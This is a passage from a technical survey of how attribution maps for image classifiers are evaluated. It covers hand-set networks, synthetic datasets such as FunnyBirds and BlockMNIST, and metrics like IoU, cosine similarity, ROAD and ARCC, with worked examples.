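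Comparing maps across rules avoids the need to choose a reference region. Several methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted every object to some degree whichever rule the network followed, so a viewer could not have identified the rule from their maps.

### A network with hand-set weights

A network that follows the right rule for every combination may still recognise a box by its corner. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues remove this uncertainty by setting all the network's weights by hand instead of training it. The images in the main task contain patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels.

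The network begins by checking the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Two small combinations of ReLUs are enough to recognise a particular number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(v) - I_{>N}(v)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(v)$ equals 1 if $v$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. $I_N(v)$ therefore equals 1 only if $v = N$. To detect an orange with the values (255, 127, 0), the network computes

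$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r) + I_{127}(g) + I_0(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is $3 - 2 = 1$ if all three values match and 0 if only two match. Later layers add up the results over the image, so the score for each colour is the number of pixels of that colour.

Every pixel in a patch adds exactly 1 to the score for its colour, so the network uses all the patch's pixels equally. Pixels of other colours lower that colour's probability, because the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The correct map is therefore known, including its signs. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, roughly half as many as a small trained ResNet.

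Each method is scored on how much of the correct region it marks and how little it marks elsewhere, and it passes if the score reaches 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with its usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in each channel. The method necessarily gives the background zero importance only when the baseline matches it, as a black baseline does on a black background. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, also passed only when it covered them with the correct background colour.

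The result for LIME depended on how it divided the image into regions. LIME hides different regions and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs, giving every pixel in a region the same importance. It failed with one standard algorithm for dividing images but passed with SAM, a modern segmentation model. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but did not separate those that supported the answer from those that opposed it well. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so they were compared with a blurred reference, and they passed for the supporting pixels.

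The hand-set network can also be used to check insertion tests, which add pixels in order of importance, and deletion tests, which remove them. Zhang and colleagues gave the network extra channels that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then compared each test's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answer. Adding the channels reduced the correlation between the rankings from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion and from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion.

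The network that provides this certainty is unlike those that people need to explain. Each number detector responds only within one brightness level of its target, whereas a trained network usually responds to a range of similar colours. Gradient methods may handle these two kinds of response very differently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not fully resemble a trained network, and they did not study transformers. They treat a failure as proof that a method is unfaithful for at least one network, but do not claim that a method that passes will work on others.

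### When the evidence covers the whole image

Cluttered MNIST shows that the object's mask can be the wrong reference for judging an attribution map, even when the network has learned the task properly. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the cluttered versions surround a digit with fragments of other images. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) made a version in which each 60 by 60 pixel image contains one complete digit and twelve random crops of that same digit. The crops carry information about the label, but none beyond what the complete digit provides.

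Kudo trained one network in the usual way and another with label smoothing, which makes the training targets less extreme. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 97.99% and 98.05%. But for most digits, Grad-CAM marked both the digit and the fragments for the ordinary network, and only the digit for the network with label smoothing.

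The digit 1 was an exception: for both networks, the maps tended to spread over the entire image, including empty areas, and label smoothing strengthened this tendency. Kudo attributes this to the ambiguity of a straight line, which could be a complete 1 or a fragment of a 1 or a 7. The network can't identify the complete digit by its shape, so it seems to recognise a 1 by the absence of curves anywhere in the image. If so, a blank corner is part of the evidence, because a curved fragment there would have counted against a 1. A map that marked only the 1 would then fit the mask perfectly but misrepresent how the network recognises the digit.

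The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from Grad-CAM, one of the methods a benchmark is supposed to test. Kudo examined 20 images in each of three training runs and did not independently measure whether the blank areas affected the score.

A simpler experiment confirms that networks can learn to use absence. In *What is Missing?* (2026), a small network had to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Both classes had between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, so the network could not tell them apart by the number of pixels. The trained weights showed that the output for "no green pixel" encoded the absence of green. An image without green has no particular pixel to mark, so *What is Missing?* proposes computing the map for this output on an image that contains a green pixel. The map then highlights that pixel.

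Changing the clutter can reduce the difficulty. *FoAViS* (2026) surrounds one digit with five handwritten letters and chooses them independently of the digit, so they carry no information about the label. Letters are never the correct answer, but a handwritten I can look like a 1. A network may therefore still have to use the rest of the image to rule out another digit before it can classify a vertical stroke as the target.

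### Switching the background on and off

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) examined how much a useful background changes the maps of trained networks. The task was to recognise German traffic signs for automated driving. A simulator rendered signs of 82 classes in front of 140 backgrounds, half urban and half natural. In the correlated datasets, each sign appeared where drivers would expect it, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, while the uncorrelated datasets used random backgrounds. Each dataset had three versions, with increasing variation in the camera angle.

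Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each of the six datasets and measured how much of the positive importance fell on the sign. They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. All the networks saw the same 16,400 test images, which had correlated backgrounds and a frontal view. The shares for networks trained on frontal views were:

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds in training | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, random | Grad-CAM, correlated |
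|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Correlated training moved importance away from the sign in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, as one would expect if the networks had learned to use the background. But with Kernel SHAP the change was at most 0.026, while a quarter to a third of the importance fell outside the sign even after training on random backgrounds. For ConvNeXt-Small in the frontal view, correlated training raised the sign's share with Grad-CAM but not with Kernel SHAP.

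The background made very little difference to accuracy. With frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.89% on test images with correlated backgrounds after training on correlated backgrounds, and 99.88% after training on random ones. On test images with random backgrounds, it scored 99.80% after correlated training and 99.83% after random training. The pattern was consistent enough across networks to be statistically significant, but an accuracy of 99.8% does not show whether a particular network had learned to use the background.

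The sign's shape probably explains some of the importance outside the sign. German signs may be round, triangular or rectangular, and a network has to compare the sign with its surroundings to detect the outline. If all the signs have the same shape, the outline no longer helps to tell them apart. Networks trained on signs of one shape put between 0.03 and 0.08 more of the importance on the sign than networks trained on all shapes. This difference is larger than the effect of background correlation measured with Kernel SHAP. The networks trained on one shape also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, so shape may not be the only reason. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that importance on the background does not in itself show that a classifier is bad.

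Importance outside the sign does not show that the map is wrong. Kernel SHAP treated each block of 32 by 32 pixels as a unit, so a block on the edge of a sign spread its importance to both sides. The share outside the sign therefore combines the effects of the scenery, the sign's outline and the map's coarseness. Separating them would require knowing how much the scenery and the outline each affected the network's score.

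### Checks for a careful benchmark

An experimenter can measure many of these effects without attribution maps, by building new composite images in which only one thing changes.

Benchmarks should report accuracy for each combination of object and background, as SMERF does. With ten equally common kinds of background, a model can average 97% while scoring 100% on nine of them and 70% on the tenth. The model may be using the scenery in images with that tenth background, so a map that marks the scenery there may be correct.

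The experimenter should also check the score, since the background can shift it without changing any answers. One way is to put each object $o$ on many backgrounds $b$ and each background behind many objects, and compare the average variances:

$$V_{\text{background}} = \mathbb E_o\big[\mathrm{Var}_b\, S(o,b)\big], \qquad V_{\text{object}} = \mathbb E_b\big[\mathrm{Var}_o\, S(o,b)\big]$$

In the bird and dog example, if the two animals are equally common and $b$ is spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, the object's variance is 16 and the background's is about 1.3. The background therefore has a small effect, so a map that gave it most of the importance would be wrong. BAM compares networks with a related method that removes the object or the background.

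The experimenter can find out which parts of the object matter to the model by redrawing it without one part, or with that part taken from another class. If a bird without a beak gets the same score, a map should not be penalised for leaving the beak blank. The result is clearest if the training images also included incomplete birds, so that such images are familiar to the model. If this test is impractical, penalising importance outside the object is safer than requiring the map to cover all of it.

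Checking whether the model uses the absence of a feature requires a separate test. For the cluttered 1, one could add a curved fragment to an empty part of the image and see whether the score for "1" falls. If it does, the reference region has to include the empty area, or the benchmark should leave that class out.

Every trained network needs these checks, because Kudo's two networks had nearly the same accuracy but apparently used different parts of the image. A second network, trained on images whose backgrounds do predict the label, is also useful for comparison. Swapping the backgrounds can confirm that this network relies on them. A good attribution method should give the background more importance in the second network than in the first. A method that marks the object equally strongly in both may only be responding to whatever stands out in the image.

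## How a map is scored against the object

Once there is good evidence that the model uses the object, an experimenter can compare the attribution map with the object's mask. Several scores exist for this, and they can rank the same maps in opposite orders. A small example shows why. Suppose a 100 by 100 pixel image contains a 20 by 20 pixel object, which covers 400 of the 10,000 pixels, or 4%. Consider three maps of this image:

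- a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same importance and so contains no information;
- a border map, which gives equal importance to the 76 pixels along the object's edge and none to any other pixel;
- a one-pixel map, which marks a single pixel near the object's centre.

The border map would be accurate for a network that recognises the object by its outline. In the formulas below, $a_i \ge 0$ is the importance of pixel $i$ in the map, $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask, and $m_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ is in $M$ and 0 otherwise.

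### Seven scores

The pointing game uses only the most important pixel in each map. It counts a hit if that pixel is on the object, and the score is the share of hits over many images:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The border map and the one-pixel map both score a hit. In the uniform map, all the pixels tie, so a pixel picked at random falls on the object 4% of the time. Because the score depends only on the peak, a map can get full marks while giving most of the background almost as much importance as the object.

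Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the game and tested it on ordinary photographs. Always pointing at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time on the PASCAL VOC collection and 27.7% on COCO. With one of their networks, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC, slightly worse than pointing at the centre. Zhang and colleagues also counted hits up to 15 pixels outside the object, because one method's maps were only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. *There and Back Again* (2020) kept this tolerance. In the example, the tolerance enlarges the target to 50 by 50 pixels, so a random pixel hits 25% of the time instead of 4%.

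The share of importance inside the mask uses the whole map:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The uniform map scores 0.04 and the other two score 1. A score means little without the object's area, because 0.5 is far above chance for this object but exactly chance for one that fills half the image. A map that covers the whole object also gets the same score as one that marks a single pixel of it. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, consider this an advantage because a network may need only part of an object.

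Precision among the top pixels takes the $|M|$ most important pixels, here 400, and counts how many are on the object. If $T$ is the set of these pixels,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Precision depends only on the order of the pixels, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. If a map gives 1 to every object pixel and 400 to a single background pixel, the share inside the mask is 0.5 but the precision is 399/400. Sparse maps are a problem because many of their pixels are tied at zero. The border map has only 76 non-zero pixels, so pixels with zero importance fill the other 324 of the top 400 places. Depending on how the software breaks the tie, the precision can be anything from 0.19 to 1, and it is about 0.22 if the tie is broken at random.

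Intersection over union needs a cut-off. If $B$ is the set of pixels above it,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

With a cut-off just above zero, the uniform map scores 0.04, the border map 76/400 = 0.19 and the one-pixel map 0.0025. Arras and colleagues criticise this score because it is high only if the map covers the whole object. The score can also depend heavily on the cut-off. If the cut-off is twice the map's average, the uniform map scores 0 because none of its pixels exceed it. That cut-off may also explain some of VGG-19's zeros on the megapixel images.

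Cosine similarity treats the map and the mask as two long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,m) = \frac{\sum_i a_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The uniform map gets $400/(100 \times 20) = 0.2$ and the border map gets $76/(\sqrt{76} \times 20) \approx 0.44$. The one-pixel map gets only 0.05, less than the uniform map, although its one marked pixel is on the object.

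Normalised cross-correlation subtracts the averages $\bar a$ and $\bar m$ first, which makes it the same as the Pearson correlation:

$$\text{NCC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

Adding a constant to the whole map changes the cosine but not this score. The border map scores 0.43, and the score is undefined for the uniform map because it has no variation. *Predicting Human Eye Fixations via an LSTM-based Saliency Attentive Model* (2016) notes that correlation treats false positives and false negatives symmetrically. A map therefore scores lower for leaving part of the object blank, whether or not the network used that part.

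None of these scores, apart from a pointing game with a tolerance, distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. The earth mover's distance does. It treats the map and the mask as two piles of earth of equal weight, and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}, \quad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \frac{m_j}{|M|}$$

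Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. A map that marks a 20 by 20 square 25 pixels to the right of the object has a distance of 25. If the square is 70 pixels away, the distance is 70, but the share, the overlap and the cosine are zero in both cases.

*XAI-TRIS* divides the distance by the longest possible distance in the image and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better. Poor maps can still score well. With the object in the centre, the uniform map has a distance of about 31 pixels. The image's diagonal is about 140 pixels, so the map scores 0.78.

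| Score | Uniform map | Border map | One-pixel map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 4% chance of a hit | hit | hit |
| Share inside the mask | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision among the top 400 (random ties) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Intersection over union | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.0025 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Normalised cross-correlation | undefined | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Earth mover's distance (object centred) | 31 pixels | 3 to 4 pixels | 8 pixels |

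The border map should get a full score if the network uses only the outline, but only the pointing game and the share give it one. Those two scores are too high if the network uses all 400 pixels equally.

### Signs, scales and coarse maps

The scores above require one non-negative number per pixel. Many methods produce three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, and some of these numbers are negative. The experimenter has to convert them, and the choice of conversion can change the score more than the choice of attribution method does.

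Suppose a map gives +1 to half of the object's pixels, −1 to the other half and 0 to the background. Its cosine with the mask is 0, and the share inside the mask is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0. Taking absolute values makes both scores 1. Setting the negative values to zero instead gives a share of 1, an overlap of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.71. Absolute values make sense if the question is whether a pixel mattered at all, which is all a mask can show, but they hide whether the method confused evidence for the class with evidence against it.

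Squaring the values also strongly affects the share inside the mask. If every object pixel has the value 10 and every background pixel 1, the share is 0.29. Squaring raises it to 0.81, although the order of the pixels and the precision among the top pixels stay the same.

Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels, using a network that answered questions, such as what colour a particular sphere is, about rendered scenes with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. Variants of summing the squared channels generally gave the highest share inside the mask, and taking the largest absolute channel gave the highest precision. They reported each attribution method with the combination and settings that scored highest against the masks, so the results show each method's performance after tuning. Tuning made a large difference for Integrated Gradients, which reached a share of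 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black baseline.

Rescaling is harmless if it only multiplies the map by a constant. Stretching the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is riskier, because it can move the zero point. For example, if a map is perfect, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, except for one background pixel at −1, stretching leaves the object at 1 but raises almost all the background to 0.5. The share inside the mask is then 0.08 and the cosine 0.38, while the normalised cross-correlation stays close to 1.

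Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, divide each map by its largest absolute value, which keeps zero at zero. They acknowledge that very large or small outliers could still cause problems. One extreme pixel shrinks all the other values, which affects any score that compares the size of the values with a reference.

Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM compute their maps on small grids, which also affects the scores. Domeniconi and colleagues give 7 by 7 cells as a typical grid size for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels.

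In the worked example, suppose the map has 4 by 4 cells, each covering 25 by 25 pixels, and marks every cell that contains part of the object. If the object fits inside one cell, the map marks 625 pixels, so its share and overlap are both 0.64 and its cosine is 0.8. If the object lies across the corner where four cells meet, the map marks 2,500 pixels, so its share and overlap fall to 0.16 and its cosine to 0.4. Only the object's position differs between the two cases, and both maps are as good as the grid allows. Smooth interpolation between the cells changes how the importance is spread but cannot restore the object's outline.

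A low score for a coarse map may mean that the map is imprecise rather than wrong. One remedy is to reduce the mask and all the maps to the coarsest grid before scoring them. AttributionLab's blurred reference for Grad-CAM serves the same purpose.

### When scores disagree

Researchers who predict where people look in images met this problem earlier. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares eight scores for such predictions. It traces the differences in ranking to how each score treats false positives, false negatives and errors of position, and to how researchers process the maps before scoring them.

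Brandt and colleagues found similar disagreements for attribution maps. They set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand, so that they could work out how much each pixel contributed, and then scored the maps of 14 methods in many ways. Four of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Precision among top pixels | Share inside the region | Intersection over union | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
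| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Guided backpropagation scored well above SmoothGrad on overlap but below it on cosine, probably because SmoothGrad leaves faint noise over much of the image. The noise barely affects the cosine, but it counts in full toward overlap, where each part of the map is either marked or unmarked. Integrated Gradients came first on all four scores, but the test favoured it because the method darkens the image, which is a good way to remove the patterns that define some of this network's classes.

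Brandt and colleagues also scored positive and negative contributions separately, using a version of precision that accounts for the size of the values. Both methods below scored lower on pixels that counted against the class than on pixels that supported it, a difference that a mask of zeros and ones could not have shown. SmoothGrad scored 0.70 on supporting pixels and 0.47 on opposing ones, and guided backpropagation scored 0.70 and 0.44.

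Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend the approach to hand-built vision transformers in *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026. They criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on guessed reference maps. They too found an imbalance between positive and negative pixels. Attribution methods often marked every copy of a pattern when only some copies affected the output, and they failed to show that an image belonged to a class because something was absent.

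Scoring a map against two masks can show where the misplaced importance went. In the scenes with several objects, Integrated Gradients put 71% of its importance on the object in question and more than 90% on objects of any kind, so most of its errors were on distractors rather than the empty background. Arras and colleagues also scored questions about colour separately, because their answers can only come from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the object's mask was a reasonable reference for the other questions too.

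### Measuring importance by its effect

A mask gives the same weight to a bird's beak and its feet, even if the network relies only on the beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by removing one part at a time and measuring how the network's output changes.

Their program draws birds with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, each in several versions. There are 2,592 possible combinations, of which they chose 50 as classes. They made 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. To measure the importance of part $j$, they draw the same scene without it and record the fall in the class score:

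$$g_j = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ without part } j)$$

When a part is removed, the program draws whatever was behind it, so no hole remains. The training images also included incomplete birds. If the remaining parts fitted several classes, the training target gave each of those classes equal probability. A bird without a beak therefore resembles the training images, unlike a photograph with patches painted over.

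To score a map, Hesse and colleagues add up its importance within each part and compare the order of the parts with the order of the measured effects. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, the score over $N$ images is

$$\text{correctness} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Suppose removing the beak lowers the class score by 5, the wings by 3, the tail by 2, the feet by 1 and the eyes by 0.5. A map that ranks the wings above the beak but otherwise orders the parts correctly has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a score of 0.95. Summing importance over each part's pixels favours large parts, so a map that spreads importance evenly over the bird will rank the wings above the eyes regardless of which parts the network relies on.

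A second score, completeness, evaluates which parts a map marks. It measures whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. It also penalises a map for marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. A third score, contrastivity, measures whether maps for different classes mark different parts.

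Every method tested was weak on correctness. The methods often found the important parts but did not reliably show which mattered most. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the three networks. Taking absolute values slightly improved its completeness but reduced its contrastivity and slightly lowered its overall score. Grad-CAM and other coarse methods tended to be less complete, which Hesse and colleagues think may be because they localise poorly and the parts are small. The methods also ranked differently on different networks, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

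Removing parts of the object is better than using a mask when the network may rely on only some of them, or when they differ in importance. It also does not require an accurate network, because the reference comes from the network's behaviour. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make this point about their version, which uses black and white silhouettes. They reduced the 50 classes to 47 because some birds differed only in colour, and their network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89. With a mask, it would be unclear whether the network had used the object in the images it got wrong.

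Removing one part at a time can still mislead. If the beak and the tail each identify the species, removing either one may change nothing, so both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes the parts act separately, which may not be true of a real network. Their method also needs images that someone can redraw and a network trained on incomplete objects. A mask is simpler and works on single pixels. It is enough to test whether a map marks an irrelevant background, provided that the background has little effect on the network's score.

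The same idea can work on photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, train a network on photographs with one patch deleted. They then delete each patch in turn and compare the fall in the output with the importance the map gives that patch. The altered photographs resemble the network's training images, but the result applies only to networks trained in this way.

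### Scores that need no mask

Most photographs have no reliable reference map, so people often use scores that need only the image, the map and the network. Researchers can use composite images to check which of these scores are trustworthy. Domeniconi and colleagues tested several of the scores on their "Where's Waldo?" images, which contain six classes of shape: circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or in outline. The shapes vary in colour, rotation, size and position. They used four networks, ResNet18, VGG11, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny (a vision transformer), all of which reached about 99% accuracy on test images.

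They computed maps with ten attribution methods, five of them based on class activation maps, and used the cosine similarity between each map and the mask as the known answer. They then measured how closely each score that doesn't use a mask correlated with this cosine. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, with the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity as the known answer.

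One of the scores was Average Drop, which multiplies the image $x$ by the map $a$, so that unimportant regions become dark, and measures how much confidence the network loses:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; P_c(x) - P_c(x \odot a)\big)}{P_c(x)}$$

A lower score is better. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with the confidence on the masked image in the denominator, but the usual form above keeps the result between 0 and 1. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score of 0.

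ADCC tries to prevent this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity, $\text{Cx}$, is the average value of the map, so a map of all ones gets the worst possible result. Coherency, $\text{Ch}$, is the correlation between the map and a second map computed for the masked image. ADCC is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is poor:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Ch}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Cx}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

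Domeniconi and colleagues tested the scores with three worthless maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One consisted of random values and another of ones with a single zero. The third had the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel of 0 and one of 1. Its Average Drop and ADCC were similar to those of real attribution maps, although it contains no information about the image. Multiplying a photograph by this map only halves its brightness, so the network can often still recognise the object. If the network's confidence falls by 10%, Average Drop is 0.1. Complexity is 0.5, and Coherency is 1 if the method produces the same map each time. ADCC is then $3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) \approx 0.73$.

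ROAD is harder to fool. It removes the most important pixels first in one copy of the image and the least important first in another, and fills the gaps with a noisy blend of their surroundings. The score is the average difference in confidence between the two copies after removing 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac14 \sum_{k} \Big(P_c\big(x^{\text{least first}}_k\big) - P_c\big(x^{\text{most first}}_k\big)\Big)$$

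Nearly all the pixels tie in the map of 0.5s, so neither order is better and the difference is close to zero. But ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a map's values to the power of 1/8, which makes faint regions much brighter, ROAD stayed at 0.71.

Their own score, ARCC, replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with ROAD:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Ch}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Cx}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

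The score fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the brightened map. ARCC agreed best with the known answer on the Waldo images. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal, given the variation between networks. Average Drop, which is widely used, agreed least on both datasets.

Average Drop fails on two datasets with different kinds of reference and has an obvious flaw, so the case against it is strong. The advantage of ARCC over ROAD is less certain. Many of the shapes are small, and any map that spreads over the image has a low cosine with a small mask. ARCC's complexity term penalises the same maps, so ARCC may agree with the cosine partly because both favour compact maps. The mask also covers the whole shape, but the networks may have reached 99% accuracy using only part of it.

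This preference for compact maps matters when people use ARCC to judge new methods. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies a detailed but noisy map from an early layer, often 56 by 56 cells, by the coarser maps from later layers. On ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.47 to 0.65 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for Swin-Tiny. Multiplying maps with values between 0 and 1 usually makes them sparser, which improves Complexity, so some of the gain may not come from explaining the network better.

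## When the object moves or is out of alignment

Most scores compare a map with a mask pixel by pixel, so they depend on exactly where the object is. Positional noise, variation in the object's position from image to image, can change what a network learns, so that its maps mark places where the object is absent. Registration noise, a small misalignment of the object from a common template or from its own mask, can lower the score of a correct map.

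### Generating the noise

To create positional noise, an experimenter draws the object's position at random from all the places where it fits. A square $w$ pixels wide fits into an image $W$ pixels wide in $(W-w+1)^2$ positions, so a 20-pixel square has 6,561 possible positions in a 100-pixel image. To create registration noise, the experimenter starts from a fixed place $p_0$ and adds a small random offset of at most $r$ pixels in each direction:

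$$p = p_0 + \delta, \qquad \delta_x, \delta_y \in \{-r, \dots, r\}$$

With $r = 5$, the object can take only 121 positions, which together cover an area of 30 by 30 pixels. Also rotating the object, as *XAI-TRIS* does with its tetrominoes, changes the pattern that the network has to recognise.

The experimenter must also decide whether the mask moves with the object. If the mask moves, the reference stays exact and the noise affects only the network. If the mask stays at $p_0$, the reference is wrong by $\delta$.

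### A digit above or below

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, studied positional noise with two possible positions. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern, a square with two diagonals. This pattern has lines and edges, as a digit does, but carries no information about the label.

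They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer below. Both networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their answers. Yet their gradient maps marked both the digit and the null block.

In a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always on top. For networks trained on these images, gradient maps marked the digit and suppressed the null block. The null pattern is the same in both datasets, so its lines alone cannot explain why the null block was marked in the first. Shah and colleagues concluded that the map for one image marks places that contain the object in other images, which they call feature leakage.

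To measure the leak, they calculated the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block. It was much larger for BlockMNIST than for BlockMNIST-Top. They found the same pattern when the classes were the digits 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten digits. They also considered whether gradient maps might retain traces of a network's initial random weights. This is unlikely, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated on four standard image collections.

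A convolutional network trained with the digit in one place may fail to recognise it in another, even though it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, the accuracy of networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top fell from 100% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They explain that the network can use the image's border to tell top from bottom, because the digits lie close to the border and units in the late layers take in a large area.

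### Why a linear model has to leak

Shah and colleagues also built a much simpler dataset, in which an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is the signal, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the label $y$. The other nine numbers are 0. A linear model computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i x_i$$

If the signal is in place $j$, the score is $w_j y$. The model needs a positive weight in each of the first five places to be right for every image. The last five places never contain the signal, so their weights can be 0. The model's gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so its map has to mark all of the first five places. If those five weights are equal, the signal gets one fifth of the importance and the four empty places get the rest. If an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, a linear model's map would have to cover the whole photograph.

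A non-linear network can avoid the leak. For example, the network

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i - \tfrac12\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x_i - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

has a score of $\tfrac12$ for a positive signal and $-\tfrac12$ for a negative one, so it is always right. Small changes at an empty place do not affect the score, because both ReLUs stay at zero. The gradient therefore marks only the signal.

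Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find this network. Earlier theoretical work showed that training an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, if it converges, leads to a classifier with the largest possible margin. The margin is how clearly the classifier gets its hardest example right, for weights of a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues proved that one such classifier has equally large gradients everywhere the signal can appear and zero gradients elsewhere. This shows that a classifier with the largest margin can leak, but not that every one does. When they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number images, its gradient weighted all five places equally.

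A leaking gradient map is not exactly wrong, because it shows where a small change would affect the score, and a faint digit in the null block might well affect it. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight. They object that people use such maps to find what mattered in a particular image, and will conclude that the null pattern was highly relevant.

Gradient times input removes the leak from the ten-number images because the empty places contain zeros, and it would fail if they contained non-zero values. Suppose each of the four empty places has the value 0.5 and all five weights are 1. The score is then $y + 2$, and the model can subtract 2 to get the right answers. For a positive signal, gradient times input gives 1 to the signal and 0.5 to each of the other four places, so two thirds of the importance falls on numbers that carry no information. Those numbers do contribute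 to the score, but the subtracted constant cancels their contribution. The null pattern in BlockMNIST could have the same effect, since it also consists of non-zero pixels that are the same in every image.

### Other methods and robust networks

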